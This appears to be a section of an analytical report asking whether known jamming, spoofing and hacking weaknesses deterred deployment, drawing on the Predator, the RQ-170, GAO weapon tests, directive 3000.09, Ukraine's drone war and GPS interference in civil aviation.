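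The early decision to leave out encryption could therefore have been sensible, but the military didn't reconsider it properly. When it revisited the decision in 2004 and 2005, it focused on the wrong enemy. De Luce reports that officers worried about Russia or China doctoring the video to deceive American commanders, and assumed that insurgents couldn't exploit the flaw. Waiting for a better model can also look like redesign on paper, even though it means tolerating the flaw in the field. The Air Force had earlier expected to replace the Predator with DarkStar, a stealthier drone that could encrypt its video, but the Pentagon cancelled DarkStar in 1999.

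The military was slow to fix the problem. In December 2009 a defence official told reporters that it was "an old issue that's been addressed", but the next day the Wall Street Journal reported that work had begun only that year. The military had to upgrade at least 600 drones and thousands of ground stations, and officials planned to finish in 2014. Zenko, in *You Might Have Missed*, quotes Wired's finding from October 2012 that only 30 to 50 percent of Predators and Reapers, their larger successors, had fully encrypted transmissions. Weight was still an obstacle, because fitting an encryption box often meant removing something else. Drones flying overseas were among the first to get the new equipment, so protected video may have been more common on wartime flights than across the fleet.

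None of this held up deployment. In the week the story broke, the Pentagon was sending more drones to Afghanistan to support a surge of troops. The Air Force was also preparing a camera system that would let one drone send at least ten video feeds at once. The military knew about the flaw and tolerated it for at least a decade, until proof that an enemy was using it prompted a gradual redesign. Publicity may have helped, but officials said they had started technical changes before the newspapers found out.

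The case fits the prediction that buyers tolerate flaws in a system they can't easily replace. It fits less well with the idea that owners who bear the losses will fix flaws early. American troops stood to suffer if militants escaped or set an ambush, yet their commanders left the video open to interception. The commanders believed those losses were close to zero, and they had little evidence to the contrary. Even in 2012, Wired's source knew of no case in which militants had used the video to their advantage, though the source admitted to being surprised by this.

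### What happened to the RQ-170

In early December 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone so secret that the Air Force had never released a photograph of it.

No one disputes that the RQ-170 went missing in Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a picture on 8 December, and state television showed Iranians inspecting a largely intact aircraft, according to CBS News' *Panetta*. Its left wing was dented, and banners hid its undercarriage. President Obama asked for it back. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said he didn't expect Iran to return it, according to Miles's official account, *Panetta defends intelligence operations* (2011).

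In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an anonymous engineer says that Iranian specialists captured the RQ-170 by cutting its link to its operators and feeding it false GPS positions. On this account, the drone landed in Iran because those positions matched its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer says the drone was damaged in a rough landing because the altitudes of the two places differed by only a few metres.

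Some evidence supports this story. An Iranian general had boasted three months earlier that his forces could divert a GPS-guided missile, so Iran did not invent the idea after the event. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the newspaper that redirecting a drone in this way was "certainly possible", though not easy. American officials who blamed a malfunction could not explain at the time how the aircraft had come down in one piece.

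But the engineer's job was to study the captured drone, which would have taught him a good deal about its systems without making him a witness to its capture. Nobody outside Iran could check who he was. He also claimed that defeating the drone's protected GPS was no harder than an earlier Iranian hack of internet security certificates. This is a much bolder claim than spoofing civilian GPS, which has no protection. *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, reproduces an extract from Wired, which interviewed Todd Humphreys about the case. Wired judged the feat far harder than Iran made it sound but said it "isn't implausible". The law professor Goldsmith doubted the story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011).

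American officials denied the claim more firmly over time but gave no more detail. A senior official told Fox News (2011) that it was "ludicrous". According to Zee News, the CIA and other agencies blamed a technical failure but were still trying to work out its exact cause. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, later said that the cause was known and that Iran wasn't involved, but he wouldn't give details. SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn't Down Captured Drone* describes an investigation into a possible mixture of pilot error and technical faults. Stephen Trimble, an aviation analyst, saw a case for both an Iranian attack and an accident. Iran reportedly had Russian equipment suited to attacking a drone's communications, but the aircraft might equally have run out of fuel.

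Official statements are poor evidence of whether Iran hijacked the RQ-170, because each government had a reason to make its claim whether or not it was true. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that Iran hijacked the drone. Suppose also that Iran would claim credit with a 95% chance if it had done so, and with an 80% chance if the drone had crashed by accident. Hearing the claim should raise the reader's belief only to about 23%. If the United States would deny a real hijacking 90% of the time and would always deny a false one, its denial should then lower the belief to about 21%, close to where it started. A wreck that independent experts could inspect, or the Air Force's investigation report, would change the reader's belief much more.

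### Whether the loss changed American plans

Within days, Panetta was asked whether the missions out of Afghanistan would continue as before, and he replied "Absolutely", according to Fox News' *What Is Future of U.S. Drone Program?*. At a press conference in Kabul on 14 December, he again said the United States would continue its intelligence operations. Schwartz later said the drones were still collecting intelligence.

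What this statement shows about tolerance of hacking depends on what Panetta believed had happened to the drone. If he was sure that it had malfunctioned, his decision to continue the flights is no evidence about hacking. If he knew that Iran had hijacked it, he was tolerating a proven weakness or relying on a secret fix. In public he took neither position. Asked about a cyberattack or jamming, he said there was "nothing that you can rule out and nothing that you can rule in". He therefore committed to more flights while, by his own account, a hijacking was still possible, which is some evidence of tolerance. The evidence is limited because the missions were secret, so outsiders couldn't count the flights and had to take his word that they continued.

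The military was already working on the underlying weakness before the RQ-170 was lost. In late September 2011, the Air Force awarded two contracts of $47 million for a navigation system that would better withstand electronic attack, the Monitor reports. Anyone who saw the new equipment arrive a few years later might have mistakenly credited the loss with prompting the redesign.

Published plans for the drone fleet allow a firmer comparison. The Department of Defense issued one in May 2011, about six months before the loss of the RQ-170, covering Predators, Reapers and the high-flying Global Hawk. Zenko quotes the figures from a newspaper report of December 2012, a year after the loss.

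| Plan | Starting fleet | Target |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | About 340 in fiscal 2012 | About 650 in fiscal 2021 |
| December 2012 | About 445 in fiscal 2013 | About 645 in fiscal 2022 |

The 2011 target is a rough estimate of D₀, the deployment that would have happened without the bad news. The later plan had five fewer aircraft and a target date one year later, differences that are within the rounding of the figures. After Iran showed one of the Pentagon's drones on television and claimed to have hijacked it, the Pentagon still planned to expand its fleet by 45%.

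The two counts may not cover exactly the same aircraft, and the 2011 plan did not list the RQ-170. A planner who took the Iranian claim seriously might have worried about every drone that relied on GPS, or only about secret flights over Iran. Most American drones then flew where nobody could do much to stop them. Goldsmith argued that they had seemed so powerful partly because they hadn't yet faced opponents who were skilled at hacking. Even if everything the engineer said was true, the chance of a Reaper being hijacked over Afghanistan may have been tiny.

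The summary table in the Department of Defense's *Annual Aviation Inventory and Funding Plan* (2018) can't show whether the drone fleet reached the target of 645, because it has no separate row for drones. It groups surveillance, scout and command aircraft together, and their total falls 8%, from 902 in fiscal 2019 to 826 in fiscal 2028. If the drone fleet fell short, hacking would be only one possible reason. The 2011 plan already called for more capable Reapers to replace Predators, and one Reaper may do the work of more than one Predator. By 2018 the Pentagon was also preparing for wars against China and Russia, which have strong air defences, and neither the Predator nor the Reaper is a stealth aircraft. The Pentagon could have bought fewer drones because it expected them to be shot down, even if it wasn't worried about hijacking.

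### Weapons that testers took over

The US military hires testers to break into its own weapons before they enter service, so there is no dispute over what happened in these attacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018).

GAO's auditors read security assessments of selected weapons tested between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major weapons programmes. They chose the nine to cover every service and include programmes with many connections to other weapons. They concluded that tests had revealed major vulnerabilities in most weapon systems under development. Testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of systems and gone largely unnoticed, partly because passwords were badly managed and communications were unencrypted. GAO thought the known flaws were probably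 a fraction of the total, because the military hadn't tested every programme and the tests didn't imitate the full range of enemies.

The program officials GAO met believed that their systems were secure, and they dismissed some test results as unrealistic. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity*, a set of slides by a GAO official (Chitikila, 2019), lists three habits that the Pentagon had to overcome: discounting results, pointing to security controls and not understanding the threat. The officials had a point, since a tester may have access that an enemy would struggle to get. But limits on time and methods also make tests easier to withstand than a real attack. Feynman found a similar pattern at NASA, where managers were more confident than the people who had handled the hardware.

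The review covered nine programmes that the auditors picked by judgement, so it can't give a failure rate for the whole arsenal. Heavily connected weapons may also be easier to attack than average. Lygaas reports that one tested weapon kept out remote intruders but was not secure against insiders. GAO also warned that a flaw found during development might be gone by the time the weapon entered service.

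That last warning matters most for deterrence. Repairing a weapon after a failed test counts as a redesign, and also as a delay if the repair takes months. GAO kept the weapons' names secret, so outsiders can't match a failed test to a later delay or cancelled order. The public review shows that officials knew of serious weaknesses and often played them down, but it doesn't identify any weapon that the military held back because of them.

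In the 2016 National Defense Authorization Act, Congress had already given the Pentagon until the end of 2019 to check every weapon system for cyber vulnerabilities and plan how to reduce the risks, according to Federal Budget IQ's summary. Most of these weapons were either in service or well on the way to it.

A military in this position has reasons to deploy first and repair later. For example, a new missile system might be worth $3 billion a year to the army but have a flaw, found in testing, that would take two years to fix before the system enters service, or four years if engineers have to work around units in the field. Waiting would lose the army $6 billion in benefit, while deploying at once would expose it to four years of risk. If a successful attack would cost $20 billion, waiting is better only when the yearly chance of one is above 7.5%. An official who dismisses the test as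 unrealistic will estimate a far lower chance.

The example assumes that the late repair works and costs no more than the early one. *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain* quotes GAO's statement that adding security late in development or after deployment is harder and more expensive than designing it in. GAO suspected that the Pentagon had an entire generation of weapons built without enough thought for security. If so, repairs were no longer cheap for many programmes by the time anybody tested them, which makes tolerating the flaws more likely and more dangerous.

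### Rules that could stop a weapon

Some weapons need approval from officials outside their own programme. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before it enters service. On paper, these are the officials whom the theory expects to be stricter than an ordinary buyer.

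The directive treats outside interference as a separate danger and requires designers to include cybersecurity and tamper protection that match the possible consequences of interference by "unauthorized parties". Tests must show that the weapon works against enemies who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. If the weapon uses AI, it should withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or signal its operator for instructions. This rule could limit the damage from a weapon that has strayed off course, though it doesn't prevent a hijacking.

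The military must put an approved weapon through both reviews again if it modifies the weapon and now expects enemy countermeasures too different for the old approval to cover. Officials must also monitor weapons in service for changes that call for more testing. These provisions come close to an official procedure for deterring deployment, since officials who learn of a weakness could delay, restrict or refuse the weapon.

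Large parts of the arsenal don't go through senior review. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, so it would not have covered the RQ-170. An armed drone whose operator selects each target counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from senior review. Certain defensive weapons that choose their own targets under an operator's supervision, such as those that protect a base or a crewed ship from incoming attacks, are also exempt. These exemptions depend on how a weapon chooses its targets and what it is for. A drone with a badly protected radio link could therefore avoid senior review because an operator selects its targets, even though a hijacker might be able to take the operator's place.

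Where the reviews apply, they rely on judgement. Security must be "appropriate", and testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the probability and consequences of failure are as small as possible. The department's head of research is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the general policy contains no figure that would force a refusal. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Experts who spoke to the publication saw the 2023 revision as a helpful guide through the bureaucracy that added no major new limits on development.

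The directive contains rules but no record of decisions. Evidence of deterrence would be a decision that cited interference as the reason for refusing a weapon or narrowing its mission. Even a published list of refusals would miss some cases, because a programme manager who expected to be refused might redesign the weapon or never apply. An empty list could mean that the reviewers were lenient, or that designers had fixed their weapons first because of the rules.

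International rules are less demanding. The UN principle on hacking and spoofing, one of 11 that a group of government experts agreed in 2019, says that states developing or acquiring new autonomous weapons should consider cybersecurity, physical security and the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons. A state that considers these matters and decides a weapon is worth the risk can still buy it and comply with the principle. The principle also doesn't cover flaws discovered once a weapon is in service. *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain* calls for common definitions, more transparency and checks on compliance, which would at least create records from which outsiders could learn why a state had bought or rejected a weapon.

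The American rules are due to change more often. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year to keep pace with AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it two months before an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The reviews will give officials a yearly chance to tighten the security requirements after a new kind of attack, or to relax them if they hinder the new command's purchases.

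## The war in Ukraine: what armies did when jamming became routine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian and Russian armies have used drones and satellite-guided weapons under constant jamming. They have more experience than any other users of operating exploitable systems under daily attack. A commander in Ukraine can see how many of the previous day's drones reached their targets, which is harder to dismiss as unrealistic than a failed security test at the Pentagon.

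The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot watches live video from the drone through goggles and usually crashes the drone into the target. Jamming can cut the pilot's control link, black out the video or block satellite navigation. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* reports from a Ukrainian drone workshop that Russian jammers mostly try to blind the pilot rather than take over the drone. The war therefore provides much better evidence about jamming than about hijacking.

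### Losses and production

The best-known estimate of Ukrainian losses, about 10,000 drones a month, comes from *Meatgrinder*, a May 2023 report by Watling and Reynolds for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. *Meatgrinder* also estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front. According to UAS Vision, the loss figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers, and the report did not specify which types of drone it covered. The figure also doesn't separate drones lost to jamming from those that Russian troops shot down.

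Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's drones face an uphill struggle against Russian electronic warfare assets* later put losses at around 2,000 drones a week and called them "unsustainable in the long term". It relied on unnamed sources and on the RUSI figure, so it only weakly confirms that figure. Its forecast was also wrong, because Ukraine built far more drones each year.

Most production figures come from the Ukrainian government or from people close to the industry. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives totals for 2023 to 2025 and a target that deputy defence minister Serhiy Boev announced at a NATO conference. In June 2026, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* judged that Ukraine was on track to build somewhat fewer drones than the target. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army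 study that drew on 38 interviews, gives estimates of how many drones the Ukrainian army uses up.

| Year | Ukrainian production | Reported losses or use | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 (Molloy) | No estimate | Covers seven companies and leaves out imports |
| 2023 | 800,000 (Euromaidan Press) | About 10,000 lost a month in spring (Watling and Reynolds) | Three unnamed officers; all causes of loss |
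| 2024 | 2.2 million (Euromaidan Press) | About 10,000 used a month (Molloy) | The two figures are hard to reconcile |
| 2025 | At least 4 million (Euromaidan Press) | More than 200,000 used a month (Molloy) | Production agrees with other estimates; use includes drones that hit their targets |
| 2026 | Target of 7 million (Euromaidan Press); on track for 5–6 million (Horowitz and colleagues) | No full-year figure | A plan and a mid-year projection |

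At 10,000 a month, Ukraine would have lost 120,000 drones in 2023, or 15% of the number it built. The true share may have been lower, since some of the lost drones were probably imports. In 2024 Ukraine was building more than 180,000 drones a month, so it is hard to believe that its army used only 10,000 a month. The 10,000 figure may cover only certain types of drone or come from an older estimate.

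The figures for 2025 are more consistent. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, expected the army to receive 3 million FPV drones that year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024. The Institute for the Study of War gives a similar figure for Ukraine and puts Russian production at around 2 million. Molloy's figure of 4.5 million Ukrainian FPV drones looks too high, since Forces News reported that the government hoped for 4.5 million drones of all types.

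None of these sources shows how many drones jamming brought down. An FPV drone is normally destroyed when it hits its target, so heavy use can mean many hits or many failures. The KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, states in a 2026 market report that Ukraine lost up to 50% of its drones in 2023 to "friendly fire" from its own jammers. That figure is an upper limit, and the report doesn't explain how it was measured. If it is roughly right, poor coordination between Ukrainian units caused many of the losses, and better coordination could reduce them without changing the drones.

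### Why the losses didn't stop the drones

Cheap drones can fail often and still have a low cost per success. The KSE Institute counts at least 215,000 drone strikes on frontline targets in the summer of 2025, or about 72,000 a month. For FPV drones alone, it gives 30,000 to 45,000 engagements a month. If Ukraine was using 200,000 drones a month, it needed between three and seven for each strike. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on military technology, puts the usual price of an FPV drone at $500, so a strike cost very roughly $1,400 to $3,300 in drones.

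This estimate combines counts that may not cover the same drones or months, and a strike doesn't always destroy its target. But it would have to be wrong by a large factor before destroying an armoured vehicle stopped being worth the drones used.

The army also lacked a better substitute. The KSE Institute traces the spread of FPV drones to shortages of artillery ammunition and to Russia's larger numbers. By 2025, drones carried out 80–85% of strikes on frontline targets. Units wanted more of them despite the jamming. Euromaidan Press cites an estimate by the Centre for Eastern Studies, a Polish research institute, that a brigade was using several hundred FPV drones a month but needed around 2,500.

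Jamming may even have increased drone production. Suppose an army wants 1,000 hits a month. If half its drones succeed, it needs 2,000 of them. If jamming cuts the success rate to 20%, it needs 5,000. Deployment measured in drones built would rise 150%, even though each drone was less useful. The army would be spending the extra money because its drones could be jammed. Ukraine's rising output therefore shows that jamming didn't drive drones off the battlefield, but jamming may still have made them less valuable.

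Long-range drones fail even more often, and each one costs much more. According to Euromaidan Press's *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025), which draws on a RUSI report, Ukraine has to send 100 to 150 drones, costing up to $80,000 each, for ten to get through. At the top price, that is $800,000 to $1.2 million for every drone that arrives. Russian air defences account for some of these losses, so they can't all be attributed to jamming.

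Ukraine still expanded the campaign, from 110 long-range drones launched in January 2024 to 7,000 in March 2026, according to Molloy. Molloy also reports that cumulative strikes had put between a third and 40% of Russia's refining capacity out of action by mid-2026. The figures come partly from Ukrainian officials, but Molloy also reports fuel shortages in southern Russia. This evidence suggests more damage than Euromaidan Press had described earlier, when it called the damage from such strikes potentially negligible because Russia can repair refineries fairly easily.

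Russia made a similar choice. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia often lost more than 75% of its Shahed attack drones, yet starting in September 2024 it raised launches from about 200 a week to more than 1,000. A Shahed costs $30,000 to $50,000, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, so at a 75% loss rate each arrival costs $120,000 to $200,000. But a drone that never arrives can still be useful to Russia if Ukraine fires a much more expensive missile at it. Jamming reduces that benefit because it uses no missiles. As the number of Shaheds grew, Ukraine relied more on electronic warfare to make them miss.

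### Weapons that Ukraine gave up

The same jamming made some Western weapons too unreliable to use. In May 2024 The Washington Post published figures from confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command had prepared between autumn 2023 and April 2024. Ukrainian officials discussed them with the newspaper to get help with their army's needs, so they had a reason to emphasise failures. But the assessments also recorded weapons that worked well.

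| Weapon | Reported performance | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell | More than 50% hit in early 2023, then under 10% within months | Ukraine stopped using it and Washington stopped sending it |
| JDAM, a guided bomb for aircraft | Accuracy fell within weeks of its arrival in February 2023; overall, more than 60% hit for much of the year | The manufacturer improved it and Ukraine kept using it |
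| Guided rockets for HIMARS launchers | Jamming could cause misses of 50 feet or more | Ukraine kept them but also asked for unguided rockets |
| GBU-39, a small bomb for aircraft | Nearly 90% hit | Ukraine kept using it |
| GLSDB, a ground-launched version of the GBU-39 | Ineffective; no rate given | The Americans worked on changes before sending more |

The Excalibur is the clearest case of a weapon that stopped being worth using. When its hit rate fell from 50% to 10%, each hit took ten shells instead of two. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described a steeper fall in a statement to Congress, from 70% to 6% in six weeks, which would mean going from 1.4 shells per hit to about 17. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes his statement from press coverage. Patt's figures may come from the same Ukrainian sources as the Post's, so they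 don't necessarily confirm the Post's.

The exact rate is uncertain because, according to the Ukrainian assessment, gunners fired far fewer shells late in the study and observers missed many of the impacts. The shell also had a drawback besides jamming: crews had to spend time on special calculations and programming before firing it, and they could use ordinary shells instead. Other Western guided shells, including some that didn't use GPS, also became less effective, and the Post found no explanation.

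Even so, both the users and the supplier stopped deploying a weapon after its weakness became obvious, and the Ukrainian assessment named jamming as the cause of the lower hit rate. This is deterrence in the strict sense, and it fits the prediction that routine failure matters most when a substitute is available. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, was discussing another weapon, which experts identified as the GLSDB, when he said of soldiers who receive a disappointing weapon that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside". He blamed tactical and logistical problems as well as jamming.

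The evidence on HIMARS is less consistent. One senior Ukrainian official told the Post that jamming had made the system "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war, and that troops increasingly fired its expensive rockets at less important targets. But the Post also reported that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective. In January 2024, Ukraine's command asked its allies for older unguided rockets that scatter small bombs over a wide area, a small example of an army returning to less precise weapons because of jamming.

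Not all American weapons fared as badly as the Excalibur. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukraine uses the Hornet, an American drone that costs less than $10,000 to produce, alongside its own models. The assessments also show that the same design can have mixed results. The GBU-39 did very well when dropped from an aircraft, but the ground-launched version failed. Ukrainian officials expected even the successful weapons to lose much of their effectiveness within a year as Russia adapted.

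### Redesigns

The most reliable answer to jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so jammers cannot break the link. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use to 7 March 2024 and writes that Ukraine copied it a week later. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. The cable alone was twice the price of an ordinary FPV drone, which was too much for a disposable weapon.

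Russia adopted fibre-optic drones faster than Ukraine. By September 2025 it was making more than 50,000 a month, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. If Russia made 2 million FPV drones that year, or about 167,000 a month, fibre-optic models were around 30% of them. The military researcher Rob Lee put their share at 30–50% in some Russian units, and a Ukrainian outlet put Ukraine's share at about 15%, according to Euromaidan Press. The KSE Institute's estimate for Russia is lower, at about 15%, perhaps because it includes units and types of drone that use less fibre.

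Most drones in both armies therefore still depended on radio. Fibre has several disadvantages that help to explain this:

- The spool is heavy, so the drone carries a smaller payload and turns less easily.
- The cable can catch on trees. Molloy's interviewees describe Russian drones in the Kursk region that had to fly slowly through vegetation, where Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns.
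- The cable limits how far the drone can go. In January 2026 the typical range was 15–25 km, though Molloy cites later reports of 40–50 km.
- Ukraine depends on China for the cable. Russia makes some of its own but also works with Chinese suppliers.

Both armies also changed how drones find their way. Schwennesen reports that Ukrainian engineers assume satellite navigation won't work near the front. Many short-range drones carry no satellite receiver at all, because their pilots know the area and can steer by what they see. Larger drones combine several imperfect methods. The KSE Institute describes motion sensors, ground transmitters and cameras that help the drone work out where it is.

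The third change is software that guides the drone over the last stretch of its flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the radio link fails. The KSE Institute reports that early versions often lost track of a vehicle when it passed behind an obstacle and treated it as a new object when it reappeared. The software also may not work with a given drone's camera and computer, so manufacturers have to spend time integrating it.

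Armies left some known weaknesses unfixed. Molloy's interviewees recall that anyone with a suitable receiver could watch the analogue video from an enemy FPV drone and work out its target, much as Iraqi militants had watched Predator video years earlier. Digital video is harder to intercept, and Molloy describes a shift towards it. But in January 2026 Schwennesen found that analogue video still dominated on the front line because it was cheaper and had less delay. An extra delay of 80 milliseconds can make a pilot miss.

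### Whether jamming made weapons more autonomous

Vignard recorded the argument that jammed communications are a reason to build weapons that need no operator. Events in Ukraine support part of this argument. Horowitz and colleagues describe autonomy as vital when jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone. They cite the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance technology that lets a drone continue by itself if it loses that link, though a human still chooses the target beforehand.

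The KSE Institute likewise concludes that armies in Ukraine mainly use AI with a human "in the loop", meaning that a person makes the final decision to attack. It found that nobody had yet fully developed or fielded AI systems that could operate with little human involvement in unpredictable conditions. The institute wrote its report for potential investors, who might have hoped for more advanced technology, so this caution is more believable than its enthusiasm about growth. It also says it can't measure the AI market, because manufacturers build the software into other products.

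Many of the drones deployed in 2025 still needed one pilot each. In June, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at distant airfields with 117 drones, each with its own pilot, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The newsletter also mentions reports that Ukraine had tested coordinated groups of 8 to 25 drones in more than 100 operations, but describes such work by both sides as an early experiment.

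Fibre-optic drones suggest that jamming does not inevitably lead to autonomy. The fibre defeats jamming while keeping the pilot in control until impact, and Russia was making tens of thousands of these drones a month. An army that can use fibre therefore has less need for software that replaces the pilot, though such software is still useful because of fibre's weight and limited range, especially on longer flights.

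Ukraine also had reasons to automate that didn't depend on jamming. It was short of trained pilots, and its interceptor drones, which chase other drones at more than 300 km/h, are hard to fly by hand. The KSE Institute reports that developers want these interceptors to handle everything from take-off to destroying the target. Such a weapon would come closer to the Red Cross's definition of autonomy than the TFL-1 does, though its targets would be uncrewed aircraft.

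The best-supported version of the claim is that jamming sped up the automation of particular tasks, mainly navigation and the final approach, while people continued to choose targets. This still reduces human control in one respect, because a pilot who loses the link after the drone locks onto its target can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view several seconds later. Scharre's worry about weapons that nobody can recall therefore applies, but only to the end of one drone's flight.

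### What a war of survival can't show about peacetime

Scharre expected states fighting for survival to take bigger risks, so Ukraine's tolerance of heavy losses is weak evidence of how a city or a business would react to the same failure rate. But the fight for survival can't fully explain such tolerance, because Russia accepted losses of more than 75% in its Shahed campaign although its existence was not at stake. Both countries were at war, so neither case shows how a buyer behaves when waiting a year for a safer model would cost only money.

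Ukraine also removed some of the checks that might have stopped deployment. The KSE Institute reports that the government left military AI out of its plans to regulate AI, and some brigades build their own drones. In peacetime, a weapon or vehicle that failed most of the time would usually need approval from a procurement office, a safety regulator or an insurer.

Other armies may not follow Ukraine, and Molloy warns against treating the lessons from the war as universal. The Post noted that the United States has a more advanced air force and strong electronic countermeasures, so its guided weapons might be less affected by jamming. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that Western forces shouldn't expect drones to fill all their gaps quickly. According to Forces News, RUSI has also argued that Russia would open a war with NATO using costlier missiles that are more likely to get through.

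The losses also fall on different people. A failed FPV drone usually costs the army that launched it a few hundred dollars, and nobody is on board. A civilian system that loses its way is more likely to hurt a customer or a stranger. Ukraine made some allowance for this risk during the war, and as of December 2025 it still banned interceptor drones over cities and other residential areas, despite the Russian attacks they were meant to stop.

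Horowitz and colleagues describe how electronic warfare sent a Ukrainian naval drone off course and it exploded in a Romanian port. Ukraine could treat the drone as one more loss in a campaign that was going well, but after a similar accident a civilian operator would have to answer to the port, its insurer and probably a court before it sailed another vessel.

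## Aviation, shipping and civilian drones under GPS interference

Interference aimed at military drones and missiles also reaches airliners and merchant ships. According to the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association, armed forces are the largest source of the deliberate interference that disrupts civil aviation. Unlike armed forces, airlines can stop operating in an area without risking military defeat. If known weaknesses deter civilian use, air traffic should shrink or stop growing where interference is worst.

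### Interference and air traffic

Aircraft automatically record many of their GPS losses. IATA gathers these records from more than 300 operators, covering about 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. Latvia's air traffic service keeps its own count for the country's airspace, which borders Russia, and Nozare.lv's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026) gives the totals.

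| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | Interference events over Latvia (Nozare.lv) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | No figure |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |
| 2026 | No figure | 848 in ten months |

Pilots report only a small part of GPS interference. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). IATA's automatic records show 50 to 75 times as many signal losses per flight in those years, although an aircraft can lose the signal more than once per flight.

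Spoofing has grown faster than jamming. ICAO's total included 25,756 reports of jamming, up 58%, and 10,497 of spoofing, up 375%. A working group convened by OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives later IATA figures, with reported jamming up 67% and reported spoofing up 193% on 2023.

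GPS interference in 2026 varied by region. In the Gulf, more than 700 flights had experienced suspected spoofing by March, soon after the Iran war began, according to RTÉ. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), ranks airspace by how many aircraft broadcast poor position data. The United Arab Emirates came second in the week to 25 November but does not appear in the 30-day table, so either the interference had increased suddenly or the data are patchy. On 9 November, a disruption affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands, far from any war (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

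Latvia's count fell by 27.7% in the first ten months of 2026. Some of the fall may come from changes in reporting, since EASA lets airlines leave out jamming that didn't affect safety and lets air traffic services combine many occurrences into one report. In neighbouring Lithuania, a regulator told LRT (2026) in March that the situation "remains essentially unchanged".

Air traffic kept growing during the interference. Airlines worldwide flew 37.9 million flights in 2024 and 38.7 million in 2025, an increase of 2.1% (IATA, 2026). Growth before 2024 is weak evidence about deterrence because airlines were still recovering from the pandemic, and there is no baseline for judging the 2025 increase. A better test is whether airlines avoid the places where interference is common.

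Airlines avoid some areas with GPS interference, but mainly because of missiles. Careen, who heads operations and safety at IATA, reports in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that flights in or through Middle Eastern airspace covered a net 73.3 million extra kilometres between March and October 2026. Careen attributes the detours to closed airspace. In August 2026, Saudi Arabia handled 33,073 overflights, up 115% on a year earlier, and Syria handled 17,293, up 267%.

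Airlines sent more than three times as many flights through Syrian airspace, even though EASA had listed it among the areas affected by interference since before the war. This suggests that interference alone does not keep airlines away. They accepted an area with unreliable GPS to avoid one with missiles. The comparison is imperfect because Syria's own conflict had eased and some airlines were returning anyway.

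### Why airliners keep flying

An airliner that loses GPS can still navigate with motion sensors, which track its movement from the last known position, and with radio beacons on the ground. Controllers with radar can also direct the pilots. Ben Mohr of Honeywell, which makes navigation equipment, says in Aviation Week's *Spoofing* that losing GPS is "not the end of the world on a commercial aircraft". Spoofing worries him more because the cockpit instruments may not show that the position is wrong.

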